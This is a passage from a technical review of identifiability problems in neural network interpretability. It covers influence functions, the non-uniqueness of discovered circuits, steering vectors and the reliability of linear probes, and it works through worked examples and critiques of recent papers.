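*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) offers another explanation. It finds that influence estimates for neural networks agree poorly with retraining, but closely match what happens when we start from the trained network and reduce the influence of one example, while penalising changes to the weights and to the other predictions. The penalty on the weights has the same effect as damping. A damped influence function can therefore be a good estimate of this local change to the trained network, even if it does not predict the result of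 retraining from scratch.

### Sampling instead of inverting

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids inverting the Hessian by sampling weights near the trained ones, as in LLC estimation. It measures how the losses on a training example and a test example vary together across the samples, the same kind of covariance that the loss kernel uses. The paper reports that the method matches the best classical influence functions, scales better with model size, and works for networks with billions of weights.

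The method no longer needs an invertible Hessian, but the localisation strength γ takes over the role of damping. If the loss is roughly quadratic, the sampled weights have covariance (nβH + γ)⁻¹, with γ added to each eigenvalue, so to first order the covariance of the two losses is

tᵀ(H + γ/(nβ))⁻¹g / (nβ)

Apart from a constant factor, this is an ordinary influence function with damping γ/(nβ). With γ = 100 and nβ = 636, the more standard LLC settings tried in Pythia-1B, the damping is about 0.16. With that damping, A in the earlier example would have an influence of 0.86 and B 0.06, although B is ten times as influential as A without damping. Unlike a damped inverse, sampling can also capture effects beyond the quadratic approximation.

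As in LLC estimation, the run can also be too short for the weights to settle. The covariance is then roughly proportional to tᵀg, the dot product of the two gradients, which contains almost no information about curvature. To check for this, we can compare the sampled ranking of training examples with the ranking by tᵀg, and see whether the sampled ranking changes as the run gets longer.

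## Does non-identifiability of weights make explanations non-identifiable?

Bushnaq and colleagues' decompositions differed between random seeds even though the language model's weights stayed the same. We therefore need to ask separately whether a network's function determines its weights and whether the weights, once fully known, determine an explanation of how the network works.

The weights of a model with a single attention head of width 64 can vary along thousands of dimensions without changing what the model computes. But if we describe circuits in terms of whole heads, only one circuit is possible, and it is the same for every choice of basis. So an explanation can be unique even when the weights are not.

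The reverse can also happen. Suppose the sign of the following output is the network's answer:

f(x) = tanh(x) + tanh(2x)

Neither neuron is redundant in Sussmann's sense, so the function determines the weights up to reordering and sign flips. But each neuron alone gives the right sign for every input. If a circuit only has to reproduce the answers, each neuron is a perfect circuit, and so is the pair.

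When the weights have some freedom, its effect on an explanation depends on the kind of freedom. Reordering neurons only relabels a circuit, but a change of basis can change what each coordinate represents. Suppose two coordinates of an attention head's value vector carry the quantities u and v, so that ablating the first coordinate removes u and leaves v intact. If we rotate the basis by 45 degrees, the coordinates become (u + v)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, and ablating either one damages both quantities. The claim that one coordinate stands for u therefore depends on the basis, even though the head carries u and v in either basis.

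### Finding every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied the second question by training networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They treat an explanation as an algorithm together with the place in the network where it runs. Some researchers look for the place first, by finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpreting its neurons. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search for neurons that match its variables. Each approach could fail to give a unique answer at either step, so there are four tests:

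| Is this unique? | Test | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | Run every subnetwork on its own and keep those that make no errors | 85 perfect circuits |
| The interpretation of a circuit | Assign a logic gate to each neuron, layer by layer, and check that the gates fit the activations | 536 interpretations per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Test two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions | Both match perfectly |
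| The algorithm's location | Search all sets of neurons for matches | 159 perfect matches for the two algorithms |

In an interchange intervention, we record a neuron's activation on one input and insert it while the network processes another input. We do the same with the matching variable in the algorithm. The match is perfect if the network and the algorithm give the same output for every pair of inputs. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs.

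The circuits and their interpretations give 45,543 explanations in total. A second XOR network helps show why such counts are so large. One of its neurons computes NAND ("not both") if activations above −0.003 count as 1, and NOR ("neither") if only those above 0.321 do. Its activation evidently falls as more inputs switch on, with a middle value when one input is on. A description with three values would cover both readings, but the study allowed only two.

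In the same network, four of 56 candidate formulas for XOR matched perfectly. All four combine the same two facts, whether at least one input is on and whether both are. Two differ only in where they place the negations, and the other two add a redundant step. The counts therefore overstate how many different ideas could explain the network. The ambiguity about location is more serious, because either of two neurons could represent whether at least one input is on.

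As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when they looked for circuits first, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. The medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation, and the circuit counts are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

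Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This is consistent with spare capacity causing much of the ambiguity. Spare neurons also let the weights vary without changing the network's output, so non-identifiable weights and non-identifiable explanations may often occur together without one causing the other.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers, with only three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. The problem can therefore persist in a larger network trained on images, although the part they searched was tiny.

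### Do we need a unique explanation?

Méloux and colleagues leave this question open. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network, and several explanations may do that equally well. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but give the same predictions.

If we want a unique explanation, we could choose the simplest one. But this did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected just because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component. Another suggestion is to test each explanation against several complementary criteria.

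Whether uniqueness matters seems to depend on the claim. One perfect circuit is enough to show that a network can give the right answers using only its first neuron. But if we want to disable a behaviour by removing a circuit, we also need to know that no other circuit can produce it. For example, if a network's answer is the sign of tanh(x) + tanh(2x), removing the first neuron changes none of the answers, because the second neuron alone gives the same sign.

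### Four ways for an explanation to fail

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems, but that better statistics would fix only some of them. It distinguishes four kinds of failure:

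| Failure | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The circuit changes when we draw new prompts | More data, and reporting the uncertainty |
| Misspecification | No circuit of the allowed size reproduces the behaviour | Reporting how badly the best explanation fits |
| Non-identifiability | Two different circuits both reproduce the behaviour | Narrowing the allowed explanations or adding interventions |
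| Mismatch between measure and claim | A probe can read a property, so we conclude that the network uses it | Suitable controls, such as networks with random weights |

The paper also separates two sources of non-identifiability. **Underspecification** means the observations are too limited for us to choose between explanations. It mainly affects methods that look for patterns in activations, such as probes, and the remedy is to restrict which explanations we allow. **Overdetermination** means the network itself contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. It mainly affects methods based on ablation, and the remedy is to test the network further, usually through more specific interventions.

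To make this precise, the paper defines an interpretability task by three choices: a distribution μ over questions about the network, a set of allowed explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = E[ D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q) ],

where E averages over questions q drawn from μ. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the smallest error, apart from any symmetries we choose to ignore. Identifiability is therefore a property of the network and the task together. The same fully known network can have a unique explanation for one set of questions and many for another.

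### Two pathways that each suffice

The paper illustrates overdetermination with a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit keeps some of the nodes and sets the others to zero. If X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the circuits have these error rates:

| Nodes in the circuit | Ordinary inputs | After setting A to 1 | After setting B to 1 |
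|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, three circuits match the network's output perfectly. Two of them tie for smallest, and no rule that treats A and B alike can choose between them. Interventions rule out both, leaving only the larger circuit. If we set A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way.

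If at least one explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only remove perfect explanations. But we have to know which interventions to add. According to the paper, this is an open problem in large networks, where two pathways may be interchangeable only in some contexts. The XOR networks show that interchange interventions aren't always enough.

If we require a circuit to predict the result of every possible intervention, it can't omit any node that affects the output under some intervention, so it may no longer simplify anything. In the example, the only circuit that meets this requirement is the whole network. We may have to accept some ambiguity to get an explanation we can understand.

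The paper argues that we can claim to have found a network's algorithm only if the evidence singles it out. This applies even if each network implements one true algorithm, a belief that might lead someone to reject this approach. When the evidence doesn't single out one algorithm, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits. In the example, we would report that either pathway is sufficient.

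### How much do discovered circuits vary?

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run a discovery method repeatedly and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights each. The tasks included choosing the right name to complete a sentence and choosing a later year than the one in the prompt.

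The tested methods score every connection between components. For one prompt, a connection's exact score is the change in the output when the connection carries the signal it would carry on an altered prompt. The methods average these scores over many prompts and keep the most important connections. Exact scores take a lot of computation, so researchers usually estimate them from gradients.

In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an exact score across prompts was often about half its mean. For gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging reduces this variation, but connections with similar scores can still be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose two connections have true average scores of 1.00 and 1.02, each score has a standard deviation of 1, and we keep only the connection that scores higher. With 100 prompts and independent errors, we would keep the wrong one about 44% of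 the time.

Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. They compared circuits under three changes to the data:

| Change to the data | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
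| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagree. The rows are not fully comparable because one of the three tasks had no paraphrasing test.

Changing the method's settings could have a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of the seven settings tested on the task about years gave circuits with an error of 0.19 or 0.20. Their overlap with a typical circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. Very different circuits therefore did about equally well, as we would expect if the task is not identifiable.

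For the task about names, however, every circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Differences among circuits that fit this badly are weak evidence about whether a good circuit would be unique. In the dead-salmon paper's terms, these results mix estimation error, misspecification and possibly non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues stress that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, since better estimates might remove some of the instability. They recommend reporting the overlap under resampling, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

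### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, respond to this instability by keeping only the components that a method selects consistently. They delete each example from the dataset with probability p, run the discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. The final circuit consists of the components that the method selects in more than a share τ of the runs, such as 95%.

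This gives a guarantee for any change of up to r examples, where each change adds, removes or replaces one. With probability pʳ, a run deletes all the changed examples, so its vote stays the same. In the worst case, every other vote flips. A component with a vote share of at least τ therefore keeps its majority as long as

τ − (1 − pʳ) > ½

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this holds for one changed example but not for two.

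The argument shows that the majority vote doesn't change, which is weaker than the paper's claim that the circuit doesn't change. With the same settings, replacing one example could in principle lower a component's vote share from 0.96 to 0.56. The component would still have a majority but fall below the 95% threshold, so rerunning the whole procedure would leave it out.

The largest guarantee, for 59 changed examples, uses a deletion rate of 99% on datasets of 100 prompts, so only one prompt survives on average. If deletions are independent, about 37% of draws would leave no prompts, and the votes in those draws could not reflect the task.

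On three tasks in GPT-2 small, certified and ordinary circuits both answered every test prompt correctly, but the certified circuits used 38–75% fewer connections. The results also reportedly converge across random seeds.

In an image network, accuracy rose from 83% for ordinary circuits to 95% for certified ones. But this test gives each circuit only images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On one set of difficult images, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network scored 7%. Such a circuit may be a better classifier for its class, but it doesn't reproduce the network's behavior on those images.

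An explanation can be perfectly stable without being unique. Suppose a discovery method breaks ties alphabetically in the network with pathways A and B. It would return A for every dataset and every random seed, with an overlap of 1, even though B is just as good. If the method instead chose between them at random, each would get about half the votes. Certification would then leave out both, and the resulting circuit would fail whenever X is 1. Stability across runs is evidence against estimation error, but testing for uniqueness requires searching for a different explanation that fits equally well.

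### Steering vectors

The same issue arises for directions in activation space. To steer a language model, researchers add a vector v to its activations at one layer, often to make its answers more polite or more positive. They usually find v by averaging the difference in activations between contrasting prompts. Adding v can make answers more polite even if v is not the model's representation of politeness.

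Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this doesn't follow. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activations h at that layer. For a small steering strength α,

output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + αJv

If n is a nonzero vector in the null space of J, then Jn = 0, so J(v + n) = Jv. Adding v + n therefore has the same first-order effect as adding v. Every multiple of n is also in the null space, so infinitely many vectors have this same effect.

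The vectors can still differ in their higher-order effects. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂² and both activations start at zero. Then J = (1, 0), so the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have the same first-order effect. Adding each vector scaled by α gives outputs that differ by α², which is 0.01 for α = 0.1 but 1 for α = 1. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove their result only for the linear approximation.

The null space may also be smaller than the argument needs. A model has far more output scores than activations in one layer, so J can have full rank, in which case only the zero vector satisfies Jn = 0. They point out that J's effective rank is often lower, but effective rank also leaves out directions with a small effect, so a low value shows only that the outputs are weakly sensitive to some directions. J also changes from prompt to prompt. If J is (1, 0) for one prompt and (0, 1) for another, each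 has a null direction, but no direction is null for both.

### Testing other steering vectors

Their experiments steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B at a middle layer for five traits, including formality, politeness and truthfulness. Automatic classifiers scored the answers. On 100 new prompts, the researchers compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random vector of length 1 at right angles to v. They measured the difference in average scores in standard deviations and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. Averaged over traits, the differences were about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. If the scores were independent, chance alone would give about 0.11.

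This is good evidence that the random vectors had little effect, but it doesn't show that they lie in the null space. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations. If politeness depended on exactly one direction, a random vector of length 1 would typically have a component of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, along that direction. It would hardly affect politeness even though the politeness direction was unique.

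In a further test with 50 random directions for each trait, the average difference exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of model and trait, and the largest was 0.29. Venkatesh and Kurapath call these effects small, but they are above the paper's own 0.2 threshold for negligible effects.

They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet their scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. They take this as evidence that many directions steer equally well.

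A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed sentiment much at that strength. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so its negative was an equally valid choice. If the component had a strong and roughly linear effect, its negative would have the opposite effect, and the two could not both match v. To show that two steering vectors are equivalent, we need to show that each clearly changes the behaviour compared with no steering.

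A successful steering experiment shows that a vector is sufficient to produce a change, but other vectors might produce it too. The average difference in activations is well defined, and other researchers can reproduce it, but it remains uncertain which part of that difference causes the change.

### When do predictions determine a representation?

For the last layer of a language model, there is a positive result. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study models of the form

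p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)),

where f(x) is the vector of final activations for an input x and g(y) is the output vector for an answer y. Suppose another model, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. Comparing each answer yᵢ with a reference answer y₀ gives

f(x)·(g(yᵢ) − g(y₀)) = log [p(yᵢ | x)/p(y₀ | x)] = f′(x)·(g′(yᵢ) − g′(y₀))

If f(x) has d entries, we choose d answers and write the differences between output vectors as the rows of matrices L and L′. Then Lf(x) = L′f′(x). If both matrices are invertible, f(x) = L⁻¹L′f′(x) for every x, so a single linear map turns one model's final activations into the other's.

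The predictions can therefore determine the final activations up to a linear map even when many dimensions of the weights are undetermined. This is enough for some interpretability claims. For example, if an unregularized linear probe can read a property from one model, an equally accurate linear probe exists for another model with the same predictions. But individual coordinates, lengths and angles can change. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but multiplying the first coordinate by 10 raises their cosine similarity to 0.98. The argument also applies only to the last layer, because later layers can undo a non-linear change to the activations of an earlier one.

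In practice, two trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) proves that a small KL divergence between two models doesn't guarantee that their representations are even approximately related by a linear map.

This is probably because the formula above depends on the logarithms of probabilities, including those of very unlikely answers, which hardly affect the KL divergence. If a model raises the probability of one answer from one in a million to one in 100,000 and lowers that of a near-certain answer to compensate, the KL divergence is only about 0.000007. But the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities changes by 2.3, and the final activations or output vectors must change to match. If such changes vary irregularly from input to input, no single linear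 map can undo them.

Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance between models, under which close models must have similar representations. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations. In the XOR networks, by contrast, greater width gave many more explanations. The two results are compatible because two networks can have similar final activations while each contains many circuits that could produce them.

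## Can Fisher information or curvature tell whether a probe result is reliable?

Two language models with identical predictions support equally accurate linear probes at the last layer, but not necessarily at earlier ones. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers catalogued many properties that probes can read, mostly between 2016 and 2019. They also warn that we need to think carefully about what finding information inside a network implies.

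People who call a probe result reliable may be making any of four claims:

- **It repeats.** A probe fitted to new examples does about as well.
- **It beats a control.** The probe does better than a similar probe that has nothing meaningful to find.
- **It survives retraining.** The same architecture, trained again from a different random start, gives a similar result.
- **The network uses the property.** What the probe reads affects the network's predictions.

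One of these claims can be true while another is false. For instance, the probe result for the unused neuron in the two-weight network repeats perfectly on new examples, although the network doesn't use the information the probe decodes.

### Three matrices

Suppose a logistic probe predicts a yes-or-no property from a layer's activations h. It gives "yes" the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−β·h)), where β holds the probe's coefficients. There are three different matrices that we might use to judge the result:

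| Matrix | Formula | What it measures | Claim it could bear on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher matrix of the probe | E[p(1 − p) h hᵀ] | How well the examples determine the probe's coefficients | The result repeats |
| Fisher matrix of the network | E[JᵀΣJ] | How strongly changes to the network's weights affect its predictions | The result survives retraining |
| Output metric on the activations | J_hᵀΣJ_h | How strongly changes to the activations affect the predictions | The network uses the property |

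J_h holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the activations, and Σ is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution, as before. None of these matrices can show whether a probe outperforms a control, because that comparison requires a second probe.

### Standard errors for a probe

We can calculate standard errors for a probe's coefficients from its Fisher matrix and the number of examples, but the coefficients can be uncertain even when the probe's accuracy is not. For example, if two neurons always have the same activation, only the sum of their coefficients affects the probe's answers. The Fisher matrix is then singular, although the probe may be equally accurate in every sample. Measuring accuracy on new examples is simpler. If a probe gets 80% of 1,000 new examples right, the standard error of its accuracy is about 1.3 percentage points, not counting the variation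 from fitting the probe to different data.

The standard errors fail completely when the classes are perfectly separable, meaning that some choice of coefficients classifies every example correctly. Doubling those coefficients makes every correct answer more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum and the coefficients keep growing for as long as we continue fitting. At the same time p(1 − p) goes to zero, and so does the Fisher matrix. Suppose we have 100 examples and one activation, which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no":

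| Coefficient when we stop fitting | p(1 − p) | Standard error | Coefficient divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.31 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 1.23 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 14.8 | 0.7 |

The activation predicts the property perfectly in every row, but by the last row its coefficient looks indistinguishable from zero.

Separable classes are common in probing because layers are wide. A linear probe with a bias on 4,096 activations can separate any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, including a random one, unless the examples' activation vectors are affinely dependent. Penalising large coefficients keeps them finite, but the standard errors then depend on the size of the penalty.

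### Would the result survive retraining?

We can't tell from a zero eigenvalue in the network's Fisher matrix how the activations change when the weights move in that direction. In the two-weight network with a = 0, lowering b from 1 to 0 makes a perfect probe useless. Rescaling a ReLU neuron also has eigenvalue zero, but it only multiplies the activation by a constant, and refitting the probe corrects for that. To distinguish these cases, we need to know how the activations change along the directions that don't affect the predictions.

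Even rescaling a neuron's activation can change the result if the probe penalises large coefficients. Suppose the activation equals the property being probed, which is 1 or −1, and we fit a linear regression with a penalty of 0.1 times the squared coefficient. The probe then explains 99% of the property's variance. If we divide the activation by 10 and multiply the neuron's outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but the probe explains only 17%. Standardising the activations before fitting the probe avoids this problem.

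The Fisher matrix also describes only the neighbourhood of one trained network, and retraining can produce a quite different network. For example, some of Wang and Murfet's networks learn to check whether parentheses are nested correctly, while others learn to compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The curvature around a network that checks nesting would not reveal that others compare counts.

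### Does the network use what the probe reads?

The output metric looks more promising here because it measures whether the predictions respond to changes in the activations. However, a probe's coefficients describe how to read a property from the activations, which may move in a different direction from the coefficients when the property changes.

For example, let s be the property and c some unrelated variation, and suppose two neurons output h₁ = s + c and h₂ = c. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its coefficients are (1, −1). When s changes, though, the activations move along (1, 0). For a network with a single output and the bell-curve model, the output metric gives:

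| Network's output | Sensitivity along the probe's coefficients, (1, −1) | Sensitivity along a change in s, (1, 0) | Does the output depend on s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ + h₂ | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe's coefficients would give us the wrong direction for both networks. We could estimate the right direction by comparing average activations for examples with and without the property, if nothing else differs between the two groups.

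The metric accurately predicts the effects of small interventions. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* moved each component's output in Pythia-1B 1% and 3% of the way towards zero or its average. The KL divergence grew almost exactly with the square of the step, as the quadratic approximation predicts (the median fitted exponent was 2.000 to 2.001). But a small effect doesn't prove that the network can do without the property, since another component may take over only when we remove it completely.

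### The Spectral Identifiability Principle

Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a test that we could run before trusting a probe. It has four steps:

1. Compute the matrix Γ = E[h hᵀ], which Huang calls the Fisher operator.
2. Keep its top k eigenvectors as the subspace that the probe will use. The eigengap is the difference between eigenvalue k and eigenvalue k + 1.
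3. Split the examples into two halves, compute the matrix for each, and take half the size of the difference (its largest eigenvalue, ignoring sign). This estimates Δ, the error in Γ from having a finite sample.
4. Pass the probe if Δ is smaller than the eigengap.

The test relies on a classical result, the Davis–Kahan theorem, which bounds how far sampling error can rotate eigenvectors. Huang states it as

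sin(angle between the true and estimated subspaces) ≤ Δ / eigengap

A small rotation changes few of the probe's answers if few examples lie close to its decision boundary. Since Δ shrinks roughly like 1/√n, halving the eigengap requires about four times as many examples.

As written, the bound is slightly too strong. Suppose Γ has diagonal entries 2 and 1, and our sample gives 1.4 and 1.6, with zeros elsewhere. The error is 0.6 and the eigengap is 1, so the probe passes and the sine should be at most 0.6. But the top eigenvector has switched from the first activation to the second, so the sine is 1. The inequality holds with 2Δ in place of Δ, so the error should be less than half the eigengap.

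A more serious problem is that Γ doesn't depend on the labels. It is the second moment of the activations, so it is the same whether we are probing for sentiment, grammar or coin flips. Huang acknowledges that Γ isn't Fisher information in the classical sense but argues that it captures the directions relevant to the task. Γ does equal the Fisher matrix of a linear regression probe with noise of variance 1, but that matrix measures how precisely we can estimate the probe's coefficients, not whether the activations predict anything. The formal proof in Huang's appendix uses a different matrix, built from scores (gradients of a log-probability), while the practical guide uses Γ.

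A probe can therefore pass the test and still be useless. Suppose one activation is random noise with variance 100, and a second is 1 or −1 depending on the property. Γ has eigenvalues 100 and 1, so for k = 1 the eigengap is 99. With 1,000 examples and normally distributed noise, Δ is typically about 4, and the probe passes easily. But the chosen subspace contains only the noise, so the probe does no better than guessing, while an ordinary probe on both activations would be right every time.

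The result also depends on how we parameterize the network. If these activations belong to an attention head's value vector, we can multiply the second by 20 and divide the matching weights in the output matrix by 20. The network still computes the same function, but the eigenvalues are now 100 and 400. The top direction now carries the property, and the probe is perfect.

A good probe can also fail the test. If the activation that carries the property and the noise activation both have variance 1, the eigengap is zero, but a probe that uses both activations is still perfect. This example doesn't contradict the theorem, because Huang presents the condition as sufficient rather than necessary. But it means that a failed test is weak evidence against a probe that uses all the activations.

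The theorem also assumes that we know the best coefficients within the subspace. In practice we have to learn them from labelled examples, and a probe's errors often come from this step.

Huang's experiments use data simulated from mixtures of normal distributions and of Student-t distributions, which produce more extreme values. The measured angles stayed within the bound with 100 to 1,000 examples, but errors became much more common below about 500. Clipping extreme values helped with the Student-t data. The best cut-off was always between the 51st and 53rd percentiles, but the practical guide recommends searching only from the 80th to the 98th. Huang leaves tests on real networks to future work.

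We can check repeatability more directly by fitting one probe to each half of the data and comparing the two probes' predictions on a third set of examples. Unlike the eigengap test, this check uses the labels and includes the error from fitting the coefficients.

### Bracket probes in Pythia-1B

The Pythia-1B study provides real probe results to set beside curvature. Its researchers fitted linear probes to the activations at layer 2 while the model read strings of nested brackets. One probe predicted the depth, which is the number of brackets still open. Another predicted the distance back to the most recent bracket that was still open. They scored each probe by R², the share of the variance that it explained on new strings:

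| Property | Bracket types | Untrained model | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 2 | 0.864 | – | – |
| Distance | 2 | 0.034 | 0.558 | 0.684 |
| Distance | 4 | 0.226 | 0.637 | 0.589 |

We can read the depth from the untrained model too, so reading it from the trained model doesn't show that the model learned to count brackets. This is probably because untrained attention heads spread their attention almost evenly over the earlier text, so their output is close to an average of that text, which already reflects how many more brackets have opened than closed. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed this, because a probe with shuffled labels would score about zero.

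The distance probe did improve through training, so we can ask whether geometry tracked that improvement. The researchers compared the probe's R² at each checkpoint with the geometric measures of every component. They used the same controls as for the ablation effects, except that the SGLD row doesn't control for the Fisher trace:

| Measure | Correlation with the distance probe | Correlation between changes at neighbouring checkpoints |
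|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Large-temperature count | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| Quartic coefficient | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| SGLD estimate | 0.46 | 0.02 |

These are medians over the 144 components. None of the local measures tracked the probe. The SGLD estimate followed the probe's overall trend, but its changes from one checkpoint to the next were almost unrelated to the probe's.

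The correlation of 0.46 is not good evidence for curvature either, because the SGLD runs destroyed this model's predictions. Much of the association also came from the size of the weights. Controlling for size lowered the correlation from about 0.61 to 0.46, and the reciprocal of weight size alone had a correlation of 0.51. With two bracket types instead of four, the correlation after controlling for size was only 0.24.

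The comparison is also limited because at least 117 of the 144 components come after the activations that the probe reads, so they cannot contribute to its result. A median over all the components is therefore weak evidence about whether curvature can identify the ones that build the representation.

In a more direct test of that question, the researchers ablated each of 27 early components at 12 checkpoints and refitted the distance probe each time. A component's SGLD estimate had a median correlation of 0.25 with the resulting loss of R², compared with 0.28 for the effect of ablation on the model's preference for the correct bracket. In the final model, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.45. The SGLD estimate may therefore help find components that support a representation, at least in the trained model. But this evidence concerns large random changes to the weights, not local curvature.

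The study's best evidence for a probe came from ordinary checks. The researchers fitted four probes at layer 5 to read the types of the four earliest brackets still open. On three new batches of strings, accuracy for the earliest bracket averaged 79.4% and varied by about 1.2 percentage points between batches. For the fourth bracket, it averaged 50.0% and varied by 3.7 points. Removing the stack directions from the MLPs in layers 1 to 5 lowered accuracy by 20 to 34 points across the four probes, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by at most about 2 points.

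These probes stayed fixed throughout, so they could also have failed because the information had moved to other directions. Refitting them would have tested whether any linear probe could still read it. However, removing the stack directions from the components that update the stack also ruined the model's bracket predictions, which would not have happened if the removal had only changed how the model encoded information it didn't use.

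### Steering with the output metric

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, work out the output metric for a language model's last layer and use it to change what a probe reads. Let λ hold the final activations, and let γ_y be the output vector for answer y. The model gives y the probability

exp(λ·γ_y − A(λ)),

where A(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The gradient of A is the average output vector, φ(λ) = E[γ], and the matrix of its second derivatives is the covariance of the output vectors, both under the model's own probabilities. This covariance is the output metric. It is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of one answer.

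The usual way to steer with a probe is to add a multiple of its coefficients β to the activations. As the example with two neurons showed, this may not be how the activations change when the property changes. Park and colleagues instead look for activations that give the desired reading, β·λ = c, while keeping the KL divergence from the original predictions as small as possible. Apart from a constant, the KL divergence is A(λ) − φ(λ₀)·λ, where λ₀ holds the original activations. At the minimum, its gradient must be a multiple of β:

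φ(λ) − φ(λ₀) = tβ

So the method adds a multiple of β to the average output vector instead of to the activations. Park and colleagues call this dual steering.

A model with three possible answers shows the difference. Let the output vectors be (0, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (2, 1) for "friend", and start with both activations at zero. The probe reads the log-odds of "mother" against "father", so β = (1, 0), and we want to raise the reading from 0 to 2:

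| Method | Father | Mother | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Adding β to the activations | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| Dual steering | 7.9% | 58.7% | 33.3% |

Both methods make "mother" about 7.4 times as likely as "father". But adding β to the activations mostly makes the model output "friend", while dual steering leaves the probability of "friend" unchanged.

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on the language model Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches images with text. They steered towards French words or from dogs to cats, for example, and measured how much unrelated predictions changed. Dual steering and the comparison method both reached the target, but dual steering generally changed the unrelated predictions less. When the covariance is nearly singular, dual steering needs damping, as influence functions do.

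These experiments test how to steer with a probe, not whether the probe is reliable. Park and colleagues assume that a good probe is already available, and they write that it is generally unclear what makes one ideal. Their theorem requires the probability of the property to depend only on the probe's reading, even far from the examples used to fit the probe, which they call a stringent requirement. If the probe has instead learned a feature that only correlates with the property in its training examples, dual steering will efficiently change that feature rather than the property. The method also applies only to the last layer, and Park and colleagues leave earlier layers to future work.

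### What the usual checks can show

Researchers already have ways to test each of the four claims without measuring curvature:

| Check | Claim it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fit and score the probe on new examples | The result repeats | A pattern that any network would show |
| Use random labels | The probe does more than memorise | Information that is present before training |
| Probe an untrained network | Training created or improved the representation | Whether the trained network uses it |
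| Retrain the network with new seeds | The result survives retraining | Whether any of the networks uses it |
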